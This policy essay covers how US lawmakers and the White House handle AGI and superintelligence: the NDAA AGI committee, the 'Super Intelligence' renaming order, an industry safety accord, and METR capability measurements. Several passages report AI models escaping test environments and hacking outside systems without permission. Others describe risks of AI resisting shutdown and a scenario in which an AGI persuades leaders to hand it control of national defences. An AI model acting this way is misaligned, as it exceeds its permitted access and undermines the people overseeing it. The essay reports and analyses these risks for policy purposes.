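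Harrigan restored a definition of AGI, but one different from Rounds's. It covered AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a "wide variety of domains", including weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, persuasion, acting autonomously and improving itself. These are mostly dangerous capabilities, so a system that outdid every accountant and translator but was bad at hacking might not qualify, although it would be a long way towards AGI by most other definitions.

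The amendment also required the Pentagon to develop its own tiers of AGI, based on the capabilities that matter most for national security. Tiers are probably more useful than any single definition, because intelligence officers need to know which capabilities to look for and buyers need to know which ones to test.

Harrigan's plan was much stricter about staffing than section 1535. At least half of the technical staff would have needed graduate training in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience, and staff would have spent at least 90 days at a time working at AI companies and laboratories. The Pentagon would also have had to tell Congress each year how many posts it had filled, a requirement that addressed a real problem. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled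 only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

The amendment then had to get past the House Rules Committee. The committee set a structured rule for the bill, under which members can offer only the amendments it has approved. It approved more than 300, as E&E News reported in *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments*. The House passed its bill on 22 July.

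Harrigan wanted his section at the end of subtitle B of the bill's research title. The compromise bill that negotiators released on 8 December, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has no AGI section there. Negotiators can move a provision to another part of a bill, but the initiative appears to have been dropped in the form he proposed.

### What the fiscal 2027 bills cover instead

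The Senate committee's version, *S. 4784* (2026), has 16 section headings that mention "artificial intelligence" and none that mention "artificial general intelligence". Headings don't describe everything in a section, but these show fairly clearly that the committee was thinking about AI that already exists. They cover using AI agents "at scale and speed", securing those agents, predicting demand for AI, and checking whether troops lose skills when software does the work for them. Two others deal with sources for AI outputs and biosecurity requirements for buying certain models.

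The bill would also extend the annual report on Chinese military power, which With Honor had wanted to expand. The heading of that section does not mention AGI. A separate section would require a yearly assessment of how much certain AI chips contribute to China's military capabilities. Analysts can at least try to count chips, but no one can measure progress towards AGI without a definition of it.

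The House text had a similar emphasis. Basumallik and colleagues noted that both chambers' drafts included provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, using AI agents and promoting competition between suppliers. The House Armed Services Committee's one-page summary, *FY27 NDAA*, lists quantum computing, hypersonics and autonomous systems as technologies to accelerate, but does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

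The negotiators worked from the bill the House had passed and the text the Senate committee had approved in June, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). Both predated Trump's September order on "Super Intelligence", so neither could reflect it. The compromise came ten weeks after the order, but a heading in its research title still refers to "artificial intelligence systems". The order did not require Congress to adopt the new label. The compromise was not yet law in early December.

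### What a steering committee can make the Pentagon do

Section 1535 requires the committee to formulate a policy and develop a strategy. It does not give the committee power to issue orders, nor does it require the secretary to adopt the policy or the strategy.

However, the committee's members have power in their own jobs, where between them they oversee budgets, purchasing, research and much of the running of the armed forces. Feinberg needed only a memo to move the AI office in 2025, and he could put a policy on advanced AI into effect in much the same way. The committee could therefore matter a great deal, but only if its co-chairs want it to.

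There are reasons to expect the second outcome. Congress gave the committee no staff or budget, and its members are among the busiest people in the Pentagon. Basumallik and colleagues warn that they might pass the work down to subordinates, who would write a report that satisfies the law but leaves the hard disagreements for later. Even if the Pentagon set up the committee on time, the committee may be required to meet only three or four times before the report is due. Basumallik and colleagues also note that the Pentagon has used similar committees to speed up work on software and autonomous systems, so the format could still work.

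A neighbouring provision, Section 1533 of the same act, is somewhat stronger. It creates a team to assess the AI models that the Pentagon already uses, and requires the team to brief Congress within 30 days of reaching certain milestones, so lawmakers can find out whether the team exists without having to write and ask. But the team's assessment framework is not due until June 2027, and it has until January 2028 to assess the major systems. By contrast, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 120 days to revise its buying procedures so that it could bring in the most advanced models quickly.

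Congress can also withhold money to enforce its instructions. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, found that the Senate bill contained many restrictions on officials' travel until they met set objectives. Two sections of S. 4784 limited travel funds for the under secretary for research and engineering, who sits on the steering committee. Neither section appears in the research title of the December compromise. Section 1535 imposes no automatic penalty if the report is late.

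The duty to publish may be the most useful part of the law, because a public report would show how senior officials define AGI, how seriously they take it and whether they think people could override it. Officials could still put the most interesting answers in the classified annex. After the report, the committee has 11 more months to refine its policies and put them into practice, with no further deadline unless Congress sets one.

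## What did the order renaming AI "Super Intelligence" change?

The order changed what federal agencies call AI, and very little else. Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), on 29 September. Agencies must now write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". Statutes, existing regulations and signed contracts keep the old term. The new name sounds the same as "superintelligence", the researchers' word for machines that far exceed the best human minds, but the government also uses it for ordinary software such as spam filters.

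### From a speech to an order in a week

Trump proposed the name in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September. He argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reported the same day that he wanted the term in official documents.

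He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". The first option won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. Stanciuc notes that the order cites no other consultation. The poll was a weak form of consultation because it didn't let people vote to keep the old name.

The White House gave more elaborate reasons than Trump had at the UN. It said the new term "more appropriately captures the promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology, as quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). According to the order, American systems far exceed what people had in mind when they first spoke of artificial intelligence. It also says that frontier systems do more than imitate or automate parts of human thinking, because they amplify human ingenuity in fields such as science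 and medicine. The accompanying fact sheet says the old name wrongly implies mere copying.

The historical part of this argument is weak. McCarthy and his colleagues conjectured in 1955 that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, which is at least as ambitious as any AI system sold in 2026. The claim about frontier systems is more reasonable, since many of them help scientists and doctors with work that nobody had automated before. But that claim supports renaming only frontier systems, and the order renames all AI.

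Trump was still arguing for the new name on 4 December. "It's not artificial, it's super," he said, calling the term much more accurate. He conceded that it might at times be "too super" and would need some care.

### What agencies have to do

The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) defines as artificial intelligence, so no system gained or lost legal status when Trump signed it.

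Agencies must use the new term in letters, press statements, websites, reports, policy papers and other non-statutory documents. Vincent also lists job titles. The requirement applies only to the "maximum extent permitted by law", so an agency can keep using a name that a statute requires. The change also applies only to new material. Agencies can leave their existing regulations, contracts, grants and technical documents unchanged, according to Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients.

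Wiley expects agencies to start using the term "SI" in solicitations and guidance. A software company that sold the Pentagon a chatbot in 2025, under a contract that used the term "AI", may well find "SI" in the tender for another in 2027. Its state regulator, insurance questionnaire and internal policy on safe use will probably all still use "AI". The company would then have to work out whether these documents are about the same product.

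*AI by any other name?*, Dickey's note for privacy and compliance lawyers, advises them to plan for two terms, "AI" and "Super Intelligence", that may refer to the same systems in some settings but not in others. Wiley warns that federal language could also drift away from international industry standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary federal guidance on AI risk, has already said it is updating its communications to include the new term.

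These are real costs, though modest ones. A company that sells to the government already copes with plenty of odd vocabulary.

### The missing definition

The order also gave Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose legislative wording for Congress. His proposal has to include a federal definition of SI and possible changes to statutes that mention AI. He also has to recommend any further executive action. On the day Trump signed the order, he called on Congress to write the new term into law, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

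The 60-day deadline was 28 November, and no proposal seems to have become public by early December. Kratsios could have delivered one privately, since the order asks him only to submit it, not to publish it.

Wiley thinks the proposal will probably build on a speech Kratsios gave to the UN Security Council on 23 September. Kratsios said that advances in the technology offered large gains in growth and science, and that governments should avoid new international bodies that might hold innovation back. He also described American work on testing models, cybersecurity and helping police deal with harmful uses. The speech may be a good guide to the administration's policy, but these points don't help anyone decide whether a given program is SI.

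Kratsios has two main options. He could keep the current definition and ask Congress to swap the words, which would mean amending many laws with no practical effect. Wiley says these would likely include the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, the CHIPS and Science Act and the laws that authorise federal AI research. Or he could write a narrower definition that covers only very capable systems. That would fit the White House's reasons much better, but Congress would have to decide what to call less capable systems, such as spam filters, and whether the rules and research programmes written for "AI" should still cover them.

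### Three systems under four terms

The table shows how the terms apply to a spam filter, a frontier model of late 2026, and an imaginary system that is far better than every expert in every field.

| System | AI in US law | Super Intelligence (SI) | AGI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Frontier model, late 2026 | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No, by the usual definition |
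| Imaginary system far better than every expert | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A spam filter easily qualifies as SI, even one from twenty years ago. People set its objective, which is to keep junk out of an inbox. The filter predicts whether each message is junk and moves the ones it flags, so its predictions influence a virtual environment.

Whether the frontier model counts as AGI depends on whose definition one uses. Superintelligence is a higher standard, since the model would have to be far ahead of the best people in virtually every field, not just several.

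Only the imaginary system gets a yes in every column. Like the spam filter, it would count as SI because it can make predictions and decisions for objectives people give it. The legal definition depends on what a system can do, so it would probably still count as SI even if it stopped taking instructions.

The columns for AI and SI are identical and will stay that way unless Congress or the president changes one of the definitions. Neither definition separates the three systems, which is fine for a law about research funding but a problem for anyone who expects "super" to set some AI systems apart from others.

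People who use "superintelligence" as a warning also define it differently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of a bill from Senator Sanders and Congressman Casar, defines it as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. A system would also count if someone could easily modify it to do so, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching people is much closer to AGI than to the usual idea of superintelligence, and today's frontier models might meet the test. The definition is very broad, though it excludes spam filters. Anyone who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

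### The accord signed the same day

Trump and six technology executives signed a second document on 29 September, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The accord matters more for safety than the order does, because it describes things the companies are supposed to do. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of controls:

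1. Controls inside the company that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from getting into other people's computer systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes what they find.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company that does its own check.
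4. A committee of independent board members that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

The line about getting into other people's systems came after Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed outside systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models went beyond their limits. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

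The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* quotes him comparing it to a constitution, but he also told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them.

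Amodei said the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who was still advising Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Both were partly right. Three of the four layers are inside the companies, and a company that ignored all four would break no law. But the commitments are specific enough to check. An investor or a journalist can ask Meta who its outside auditor is and which board members receive the reports, and having no answer would embarrass the company. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work on standards, and they acknowledged in the text that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

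The accord uses "Super Intelligence" more narrowly than the order does. Its controls apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models, not to makers of other AI such as spam filters. The White House therefore endorsed two meanings of the term within a day.

### A task force and an enemy

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the force's other members.

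Giella calls this body the Super Intelligence Task Force and credits it with new compliance guidance. But the guidance came from the Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force, which may be a separate group.

Four days after announcing the force, Trump posted on Truth Social that anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" was "THE ENEMY". Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026) cites an Axios report that the White House itself was still using the older term. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announcing the new name appeared under a website menu that listed "Lead the World in AI" as a top priority and linked to AI.gov.

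The post has no legal force and adds no penalty to the order. It may still have made some officials more careful about what they wrote, but that effect would be hard to separate from ordinary obedience to a presidential order.

### Who still says AI

Giella found in early December that officials had mostly complied, but that several large agencies were using both terms. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen the AI supply chain, calls it the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but uses "AI" four times further down.

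The Department of Energy announced research awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects it listed from its Office of Science have "AI" in their names, including AI-extended Interfacial Separations (AXIS).

Mixed usage is about what one would expect two months after an order that came with little warning, and it doesn't look like defiance. Researchers choose project names when they apply for funding, often long before an announcement, and somebody has to edit old web pages by hand.

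California's governor, Gavin Newsom, openly resisted the change. On 30 September he signed an order that keeps "artificial intelligence" in use at state agencies "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". Giella says this directly contradicts Trump's order. The policies conflict, but nobody has to disobey either order, because Trump's covers federal agencies and Newsom's covers state ones. AI companies that deal with both governments will encounter both terms.

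On 1 December, Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who had taken part in the AGI forum at the Capitol a year earlier, wrote that from the following year Congress "will not call artificial intelligence by the term SI". He made an exception for a frontier language model that had reached, or was close to, "the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu was objecting to the government's use of the term for ordinary software.

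One member of Congress cannot guarantee what all 535 will do, but the early evidence supports him. The compromise defence bill of 8 December still refers to AI by its old name and leaves out the change to the Pentagon's legal name. Republicans were not prepared to insist on the Pentagon change, and they have had much less time to become committed to renaming AI.

### The Pentagon's new sign

The Pentagon took about six weeks to rename its central AI office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November. The office also got a new logo, social media accounts and web address, SI.mil in place of AI.mil. The change was to spread through the department's software and headquarters over the following weeks.

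Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, called the new name "a clear signal of where the Department of War is going". He said the office had "moved beyond experimental prototypes" and would use "sovereign Super Intelligence" to secure military superiority in every domain, according to Newsroom America. The announcement does not explain what makes Super Intelligence sovereign. It also gives the office the mission of enabling an "SI-First" military. The order defines Super Intelligence so broadly that a military could qualify by relying heavily on spam filters and maintenance forecasts.

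The announcement is clearer about what stays the same than about what changes. According to the announcement, the office's existing work, including Maven and the War Data Platform, continues "uninterrupted under the new banner", so officers using Maven would have had the same software on 13 November as on 12 November.

The complaints are mostly about the website, which no longer shows who runs Maven. Colonel Molly Solsbury, the programme director who has reportedly left, had apparently got the job only in August, according to Vincent.

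Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who now runs an AI start-up, accepted that reorganising is normal. "But who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail," he told Vincent. He thought removing the information made a hard transition harder. A former military official warned that secrecy raised the risk of someone misusing AI, because it is now so involved in planning and carrying out missions.

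Kong's point is hard to rebut. Maven helps commanders find targets, and Congress, suppliers and the troops who use it all have good reason to want to know who is accountable for it. A foreign spy would learn little from the name of a programme director whom the Pentagon had already identified in the summer. But Trump's order is not to blame for the missing names. It required a new name for the technology, not the removal of people's names from a website, and the office could restore them without violating the order.

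### Does the name speed anything up?

According to Vincent, Trump and his staff suggested that the new term would keep the government committed to accelerating the technology, so that it could counter adversaries who are also advancing. The idea has some merit. Jack Shanahan's complaint about the AI office's demotion in 2025 also assumed that the troops notice such signals. If officials infer priorities from an office's rank, they might also infer them from a grand new name and the president's obvious attention.

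There is no evidence yet that the renaming has sped up the Pentagon's adoption of AI. Testing this would require comparing how long the Pentagon takes to approve a new AI tool, or how many people use one each week, before and after September. Nobody seems to have published such figures, and two months would be too short to learn much from them. Maven has been spreading quickly through the military this year, but Vincent attributes that largely to an instruction from Pentagon leaders in the spring, months before the renaming, to make it a permanent programme. The renaming also left Stanley's office under the research chief, where the 2025 demotion had put it, though moving it back up would have been a stronger signal than a logo.

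Guy Zidkia, who runs the AI company mylo AI, offered Giella a more modest defence. He said the name does not create a technological revolution but "acknowledges the direction of the one already underway", which makes it a forecast. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) similarly reports that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. The forecast may turn out to be right, but the name is confusing for an office that supplies software to soldiers today.

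The objection to the name is that people already used "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than humans. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that it was coming soon. He found it hard to imagine people staying in control of systems "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Sanders wants to ban such systems. A listener who has heard that the government runs on Super Intelligence, and that children can enter a White House competition to explore it, may reasonably wonder why anyone is worried. Another might conclude that even ordinary AI, such as a spam filter, is dangerous.

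Only capital letters and a space distinguish the order's "Super Intelligence" from "superintelligence", and publications have already confused the two. The headline of Giella's article calls the change a "superintelligence rebrand". The summary above Dickey's note for lawyers says that agencies must use "superintelligence", although the note itself uses the correct term. If a magazine and a specialist publication both make this mistake, most readers will too. The two terms also sound the same when spoken, whether at a press conference or in talks with China.

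The objection is therefore stronger than the claim about speed, though the harm is easy to exaggerate. Researchers will keep using "superintelligence" as they always have, and a court would look at the definition in the law before it. The confusion is most likely to matter when officials have to discuss current and hypothetical AI in the same document, as the Pentagon's AI futures committee must do in a report due by 31 January. Trump's order covers reports, so the committee may have to call today's chatbots "Super Intelligence" and find another way to describe hypothetical superintelligence to Congress.

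## Are AGI and superintelligence useful terms for policy?

The terms AGI and superintelligence help officials decide what to prepare for, because both describe AI that could matter enormously. They are poor terms for writing rules, because nobody can show that a given system has become AGI. A law that took effect when AGI arrived would begin with a dispute about whether it had. A rule about a specific ability, such as breaking into computer networks without human help, is easier to apply. Critics and defenders of the terms disagree less than the titles of their articles suggest, since some of the sharpest critics still want officials to think about AGI, and defenders admit that much about it is uncertain.

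### A term without a test

Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, complains that definitions of AGI are "all over the map", ranging from matching human intelligence to creating a new form of superintelligent life. The Federation of American Scientists notes that even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called AGI "not a super useful term". *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, praises the White House for leaving this "arbitrary term" out of its AI Action Plan.

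The lack of a test for AGI would cause trouble as soon as someone's money or freedom depended on whether a system qualified. Suppose a law required companies to notify the Pentagon within a week of building AGI. A company could choose a definition that its model met if it wanted attention, or one that its model failed if it wanted to keep quiet, and officials would have no way to prove it wrong.

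The best defence of the term AGI is that governments often plan for things they cannot define exactly. A health ministry can stockpile masks without settling how many countries must have cases before an outbreak becomes a pandemic. Congress likewise told the Pentagon's AI futures committee to study AGI without defining it. This is a good reason to use the term in plans and studies, but it doesn't help the official who has to decide whether the notification law applies.

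Superintelligence would be easier to recognize than AGI. If a system far exceeded the best people in virtually every field, most observers would probably notice. But a rule that took effect only then would be of little use, because the people enforcing it would already be dealing with something much more capable than themselves.

### The finish line

*The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a 2025 Foreign Affairs essay republished on Eric Vandenbroeck's website, objects to the idea of a winner-take-all race that ends when somebody reaches AGI. It argues that important technologies have rarely worked this way. Alessandro Volta invented the battery in 1799 and Nikola Tesla developed alternating current in the late 1880s, but most homes had no power outlets until many years later, and nobody captured the world market for electricity. Nikolaus Otto, a German, invented the modern combustion engine in 1876,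 but the American company Ford came to dominate early car making because it was better at production.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly argue that AGI is not a clear or actionable threshold, and that AI's effects will depend on how it spreads over a long period, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2025). Elsewhere they call this view "AI as normal technology". On this view, AI can be very important, as electricity was, but people and organisations still need time to change how they work.

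However, people who expect AGI to matter suddenly usually have in mind I. J. Good's idea of machines that build better machines, something electricity could not do. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' forum expected the necessary abilities to appear unevenly, a piece at a time, but several speakers thought that partial advances in reasoning could have outsized effects.

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Outsiders can't check these estimates properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers (METR, *Independent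 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

A doubling would be a large change and hard to reconcile with the view that AI is just another technology, but it would fall well short of a sudden leap. Progress is also uneven. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help and handled 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running finished models, according to the company's own figures, reported by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. It would be difficult to pick the day when such a mix of abilities became "general".

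### Who gains from the talk

The AI Now Institute thinks AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments". If AGI is coming soon and will solve the hardest problems, almost any investment in data centres looks worth the environmental damage. If it is also inevitable, governments have an excuse to do little about the harm AI already causes. The institute thinks warnings of extinction help the industry too, because they make flawed products sound all-powerful and encourage an arms race with China.

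CNAS makes a similar argument about schools. When company executives predict that entry-level jobs will vanish, anxious parents and teachers push students towards AI tools, and the result is "more revenue for the labs". Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* goes further and calls claims of AGI a cover for abandoning the current social contract.

The institute also cites the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars in the 1980s. It was supposed to produce general advances in AI and new military capabilities. Fear of Japanese dominance helped to win support for it, much as fear of China does for AI programmes now. The initiative did not achieve even its own goals.

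The fact that AI companies benefit from talk of AGI is a good reason to ask them for evidence, but it doesn't show that their predictions are wrong. The link between such talk and light regulation is also weaker than it looks, because companies can apparently get what they want from Washington without using the term. David Sacks argued for a hands-off approach while dismissing predictions of a rapid leap to AGI. The AI Action Plan never mentioned AGI, yet the Foreign Affairs essay quotes Time magazine's judgment that the plan would fulfil "many of the greatest policy wishes of the top AI companies".

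### Attention and adoption

The critics' most practical complaint is that the focus on AGI distracts officials from using the AI they already have. The Foreign Affairs essay warns that a country could keep inventing the best models and still fall behind one that used them better. It cites industry surveys in which 88% of AI pilot projects never reached production. It recommends that Washington train public employees, modernise its computers and data, and buy AI for dull but valuable work such as maintenance, logistics and acquisition paperwork.

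This is a strong argument against a Manhattan Project for AGI, which would compete with adoption for money, chips and electricity, but a much weaker one against an occasional meeting of senior officials. The essay says that nobody should give up thinking about AGI, and that support for research and the power supply would help with both goals.

Expectations about AGI also affect how sensibly a government adopts AI. A buyer who thinks models will be much the same in five years can sign a long contract and train staff once, but one who expects them to be far more capable in two years should want shorter contracts and repeated testing. Officials therefore need some view of where AI is heading, even if they care only about adoption.

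### A million programmers

Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND argued for planning before a Senate cybersecurity subcommittee on 25 March 2025. The subcommittee's chairman, Mike Rounds, introduced his bill for an AGI steering committee four months later. In his written testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if a leading AI company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of people, available "at the touch of a button".

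Such a model could find weaknesses in software far faster than anyone could fix them, or fix them far faster than anyone could exploit them. Which of these happened might depend on who got access first. The government would have to decide quickly whether to delay the release and which systems to protect, and it would do better if it had thought about this beforehand. Mitre set out five problems that AGI might cause:

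1. a sudden, decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim can't hit back
2. a wider shift in military power, for example in whether forces can still hide from those looking for them
3. help for amateurs who want to make dangerous weapons
4. AI that acts independently, possibly resisting attempts to turn it off
5. instability as countries and companies race, including attacks based on a mistaken view of what a rival has

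The first two problems call for quite different preparations. If a decisive weapon is possible, being first matters a great deal. But Mitre also said that, historically, adopting a technology had mattered more than being first to the breakthrough, which is close to what the Foreign Affairs essay argues. He did not say which of the two was more likely. He offered all five problems as a checklist for the Pentagon's next defence strategy, which seems about right given how little anyone knew.

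Events since then have supported Mitre on some points. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. CNAS describes this as the first publicly known incident of its kind. The escape resembles Mitre's fourth problem, in which AI would "break out of the box". Officials' alarm over Anthropic's Mythos also bore out his worry about hacking. However, nobody has carried out the kind of devastating cyberattack he described in his first problem.

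None of these events depended on whether the model was AGI, and neither does Mitre's own example. "A million top programmers" specifies a skill, a standard and a quantity. A model with that ability would be just as alarming if it wrote poor poetry and therefore failed IBM's definition. The best argument for taking AGI seriously is therefore a reason to prepare for particular abilities.

At the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat and former programmer, asked for a common policy language that was nimble but still allowed effective oversight. Mitre did not define AGI in his answer. He said companies release models "with no user manual", and he wanted each new model tested for what it could do in cyberattack and defence, or to help a non-expert design a bioweapon. He left it to the government to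 decide what to do about the results. He also told Rounds that the government should plan for contingencies such as losing control of AI or being surprised by a Chinese lead.

### AGI as a break in war

In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2026) expects AGI within a decade and thinks no existing military framework could contain or manage it. In his opening scenario, an American AGI persuades leaders in May 2030 to give it control of the country's defences. A Chinese AGI responds, the two destroy each other, and people are left with seventeenth-century technology.

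Zweibelson says today's AI can help a student write a doctoral dissertation but can't yet produce one that competes with human work. Once it can, he argues, 1,000 copies could write 1,000 dissertations in a month and use the findings to improve themselves, and later versions might write a million in an hour. In his view, whoever had such a system first would gain scientific and military power that nobody else could match. He likens the step from AI to AGI to the step from atomic bombs to hydrogen bombs, a comparison he borrows from the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner.

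The point about copying is a good one. A brilliant scientist takes decades to train, whereas a company can run a second copy of a model as soon as it has the computers. But many dissertations depend on experiments, and a thousand copies of an AI biologist would still have to wait for cells to grow. The argument also moves too easily from AI that equals a doctoral student to AI that nobody can understand or resist. Zweibelson treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, which hides the size of that step.

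His view is also hard to use for planning. If no conventional preparation could work against AGI, a commander has little reason to choose one over another. Mitre's example of a million programmers at least suggests some immediate tasks, such as finding out which military networks run old software.

Zweibelson was right to expect fast progress. In February 2026, he reported that language models were scoring about 42% on Humanity's Last Exam, and in November Anthropic announced a score of 74.2%. However, strategists can learn fairly little about war from exam scores.

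### What the doubters expected

Early in 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed nearly 500 AI researchers. The AI Now Institute reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. In the same survey, 84% said the neural networks behind large models were insufficient to achieve it. Critics of AGI talk have cited these findings.

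Models have since improved very quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reported that in March 2025 the best ones succeeded about half the time on software and research tasks that took people around 50 minutes. By November 2026 the figure had risen about 32-fold, to 27 hours, although METR had changed some of the tasks. In early 2026 a METR researcher wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again* because her forecasts from the previous month already looked much too conservative. The old trend had implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026.

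These results don't show that the 76% were wrong. The survey question was about scaling up current approaches, and some of the gains came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers to practice problems. Developers were already using that method in early 2025, so whether this counts as scaling up a current approach depends on how one reads the question. The respondents also had no agreed definition of AGI, so it's unclear what result would refute them.

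But anyone who took the survey to mean that progress would soon stall should reconsider. The claim in the Foreign Affairs essay that models had the same problem with "shallow reasoning" as in 2022 also looks outdated. The survey is now well over a year and a half old, which is a long time in this field, so officials who want to know what researchers think should ask them again.

### Measuring tasks in hours

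METR's time horizon is probably the best-known attempt to track general progress in AI without defining AGI. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

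A model's chance of success on a task is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% when t equals h. If b were 1, the chance would be 80% when t is a quarter of h.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's latest results on 20 November. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and the 27-hour figure came from new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR had warned since May that its old task set was unreliable above 16 hours, so it needed new tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the old set took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

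A horizon of 27 hours refers to tasks that take people about 27 hours, not to how long a model can work alone. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model should succeed at about half of the tasks at its horizon, but its chances vary from task to task. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, the agent always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

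The measure also gives little information about work outside computing. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer visually. One model had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee. Even in software, the people METR times are more like new hires than experienced staff, because they start each task without knowing the project. Someone familiar with the project would usually be faster.

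Models also fall short on judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, who found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, who has criticized the use of AGI as a milestone, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the results. The term "general intelligence" would be an odd fit for a model that can repair a large program but can't tell a useful research project from a useless one, though such a model could still be very good at hacking.

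The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than any single figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also found that the tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours.

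The harshest criticism is that real work looks nothing like the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours also suggests that the extrapolations are too long, since it would put the 50% horizon for that work at roughly two or three hours.

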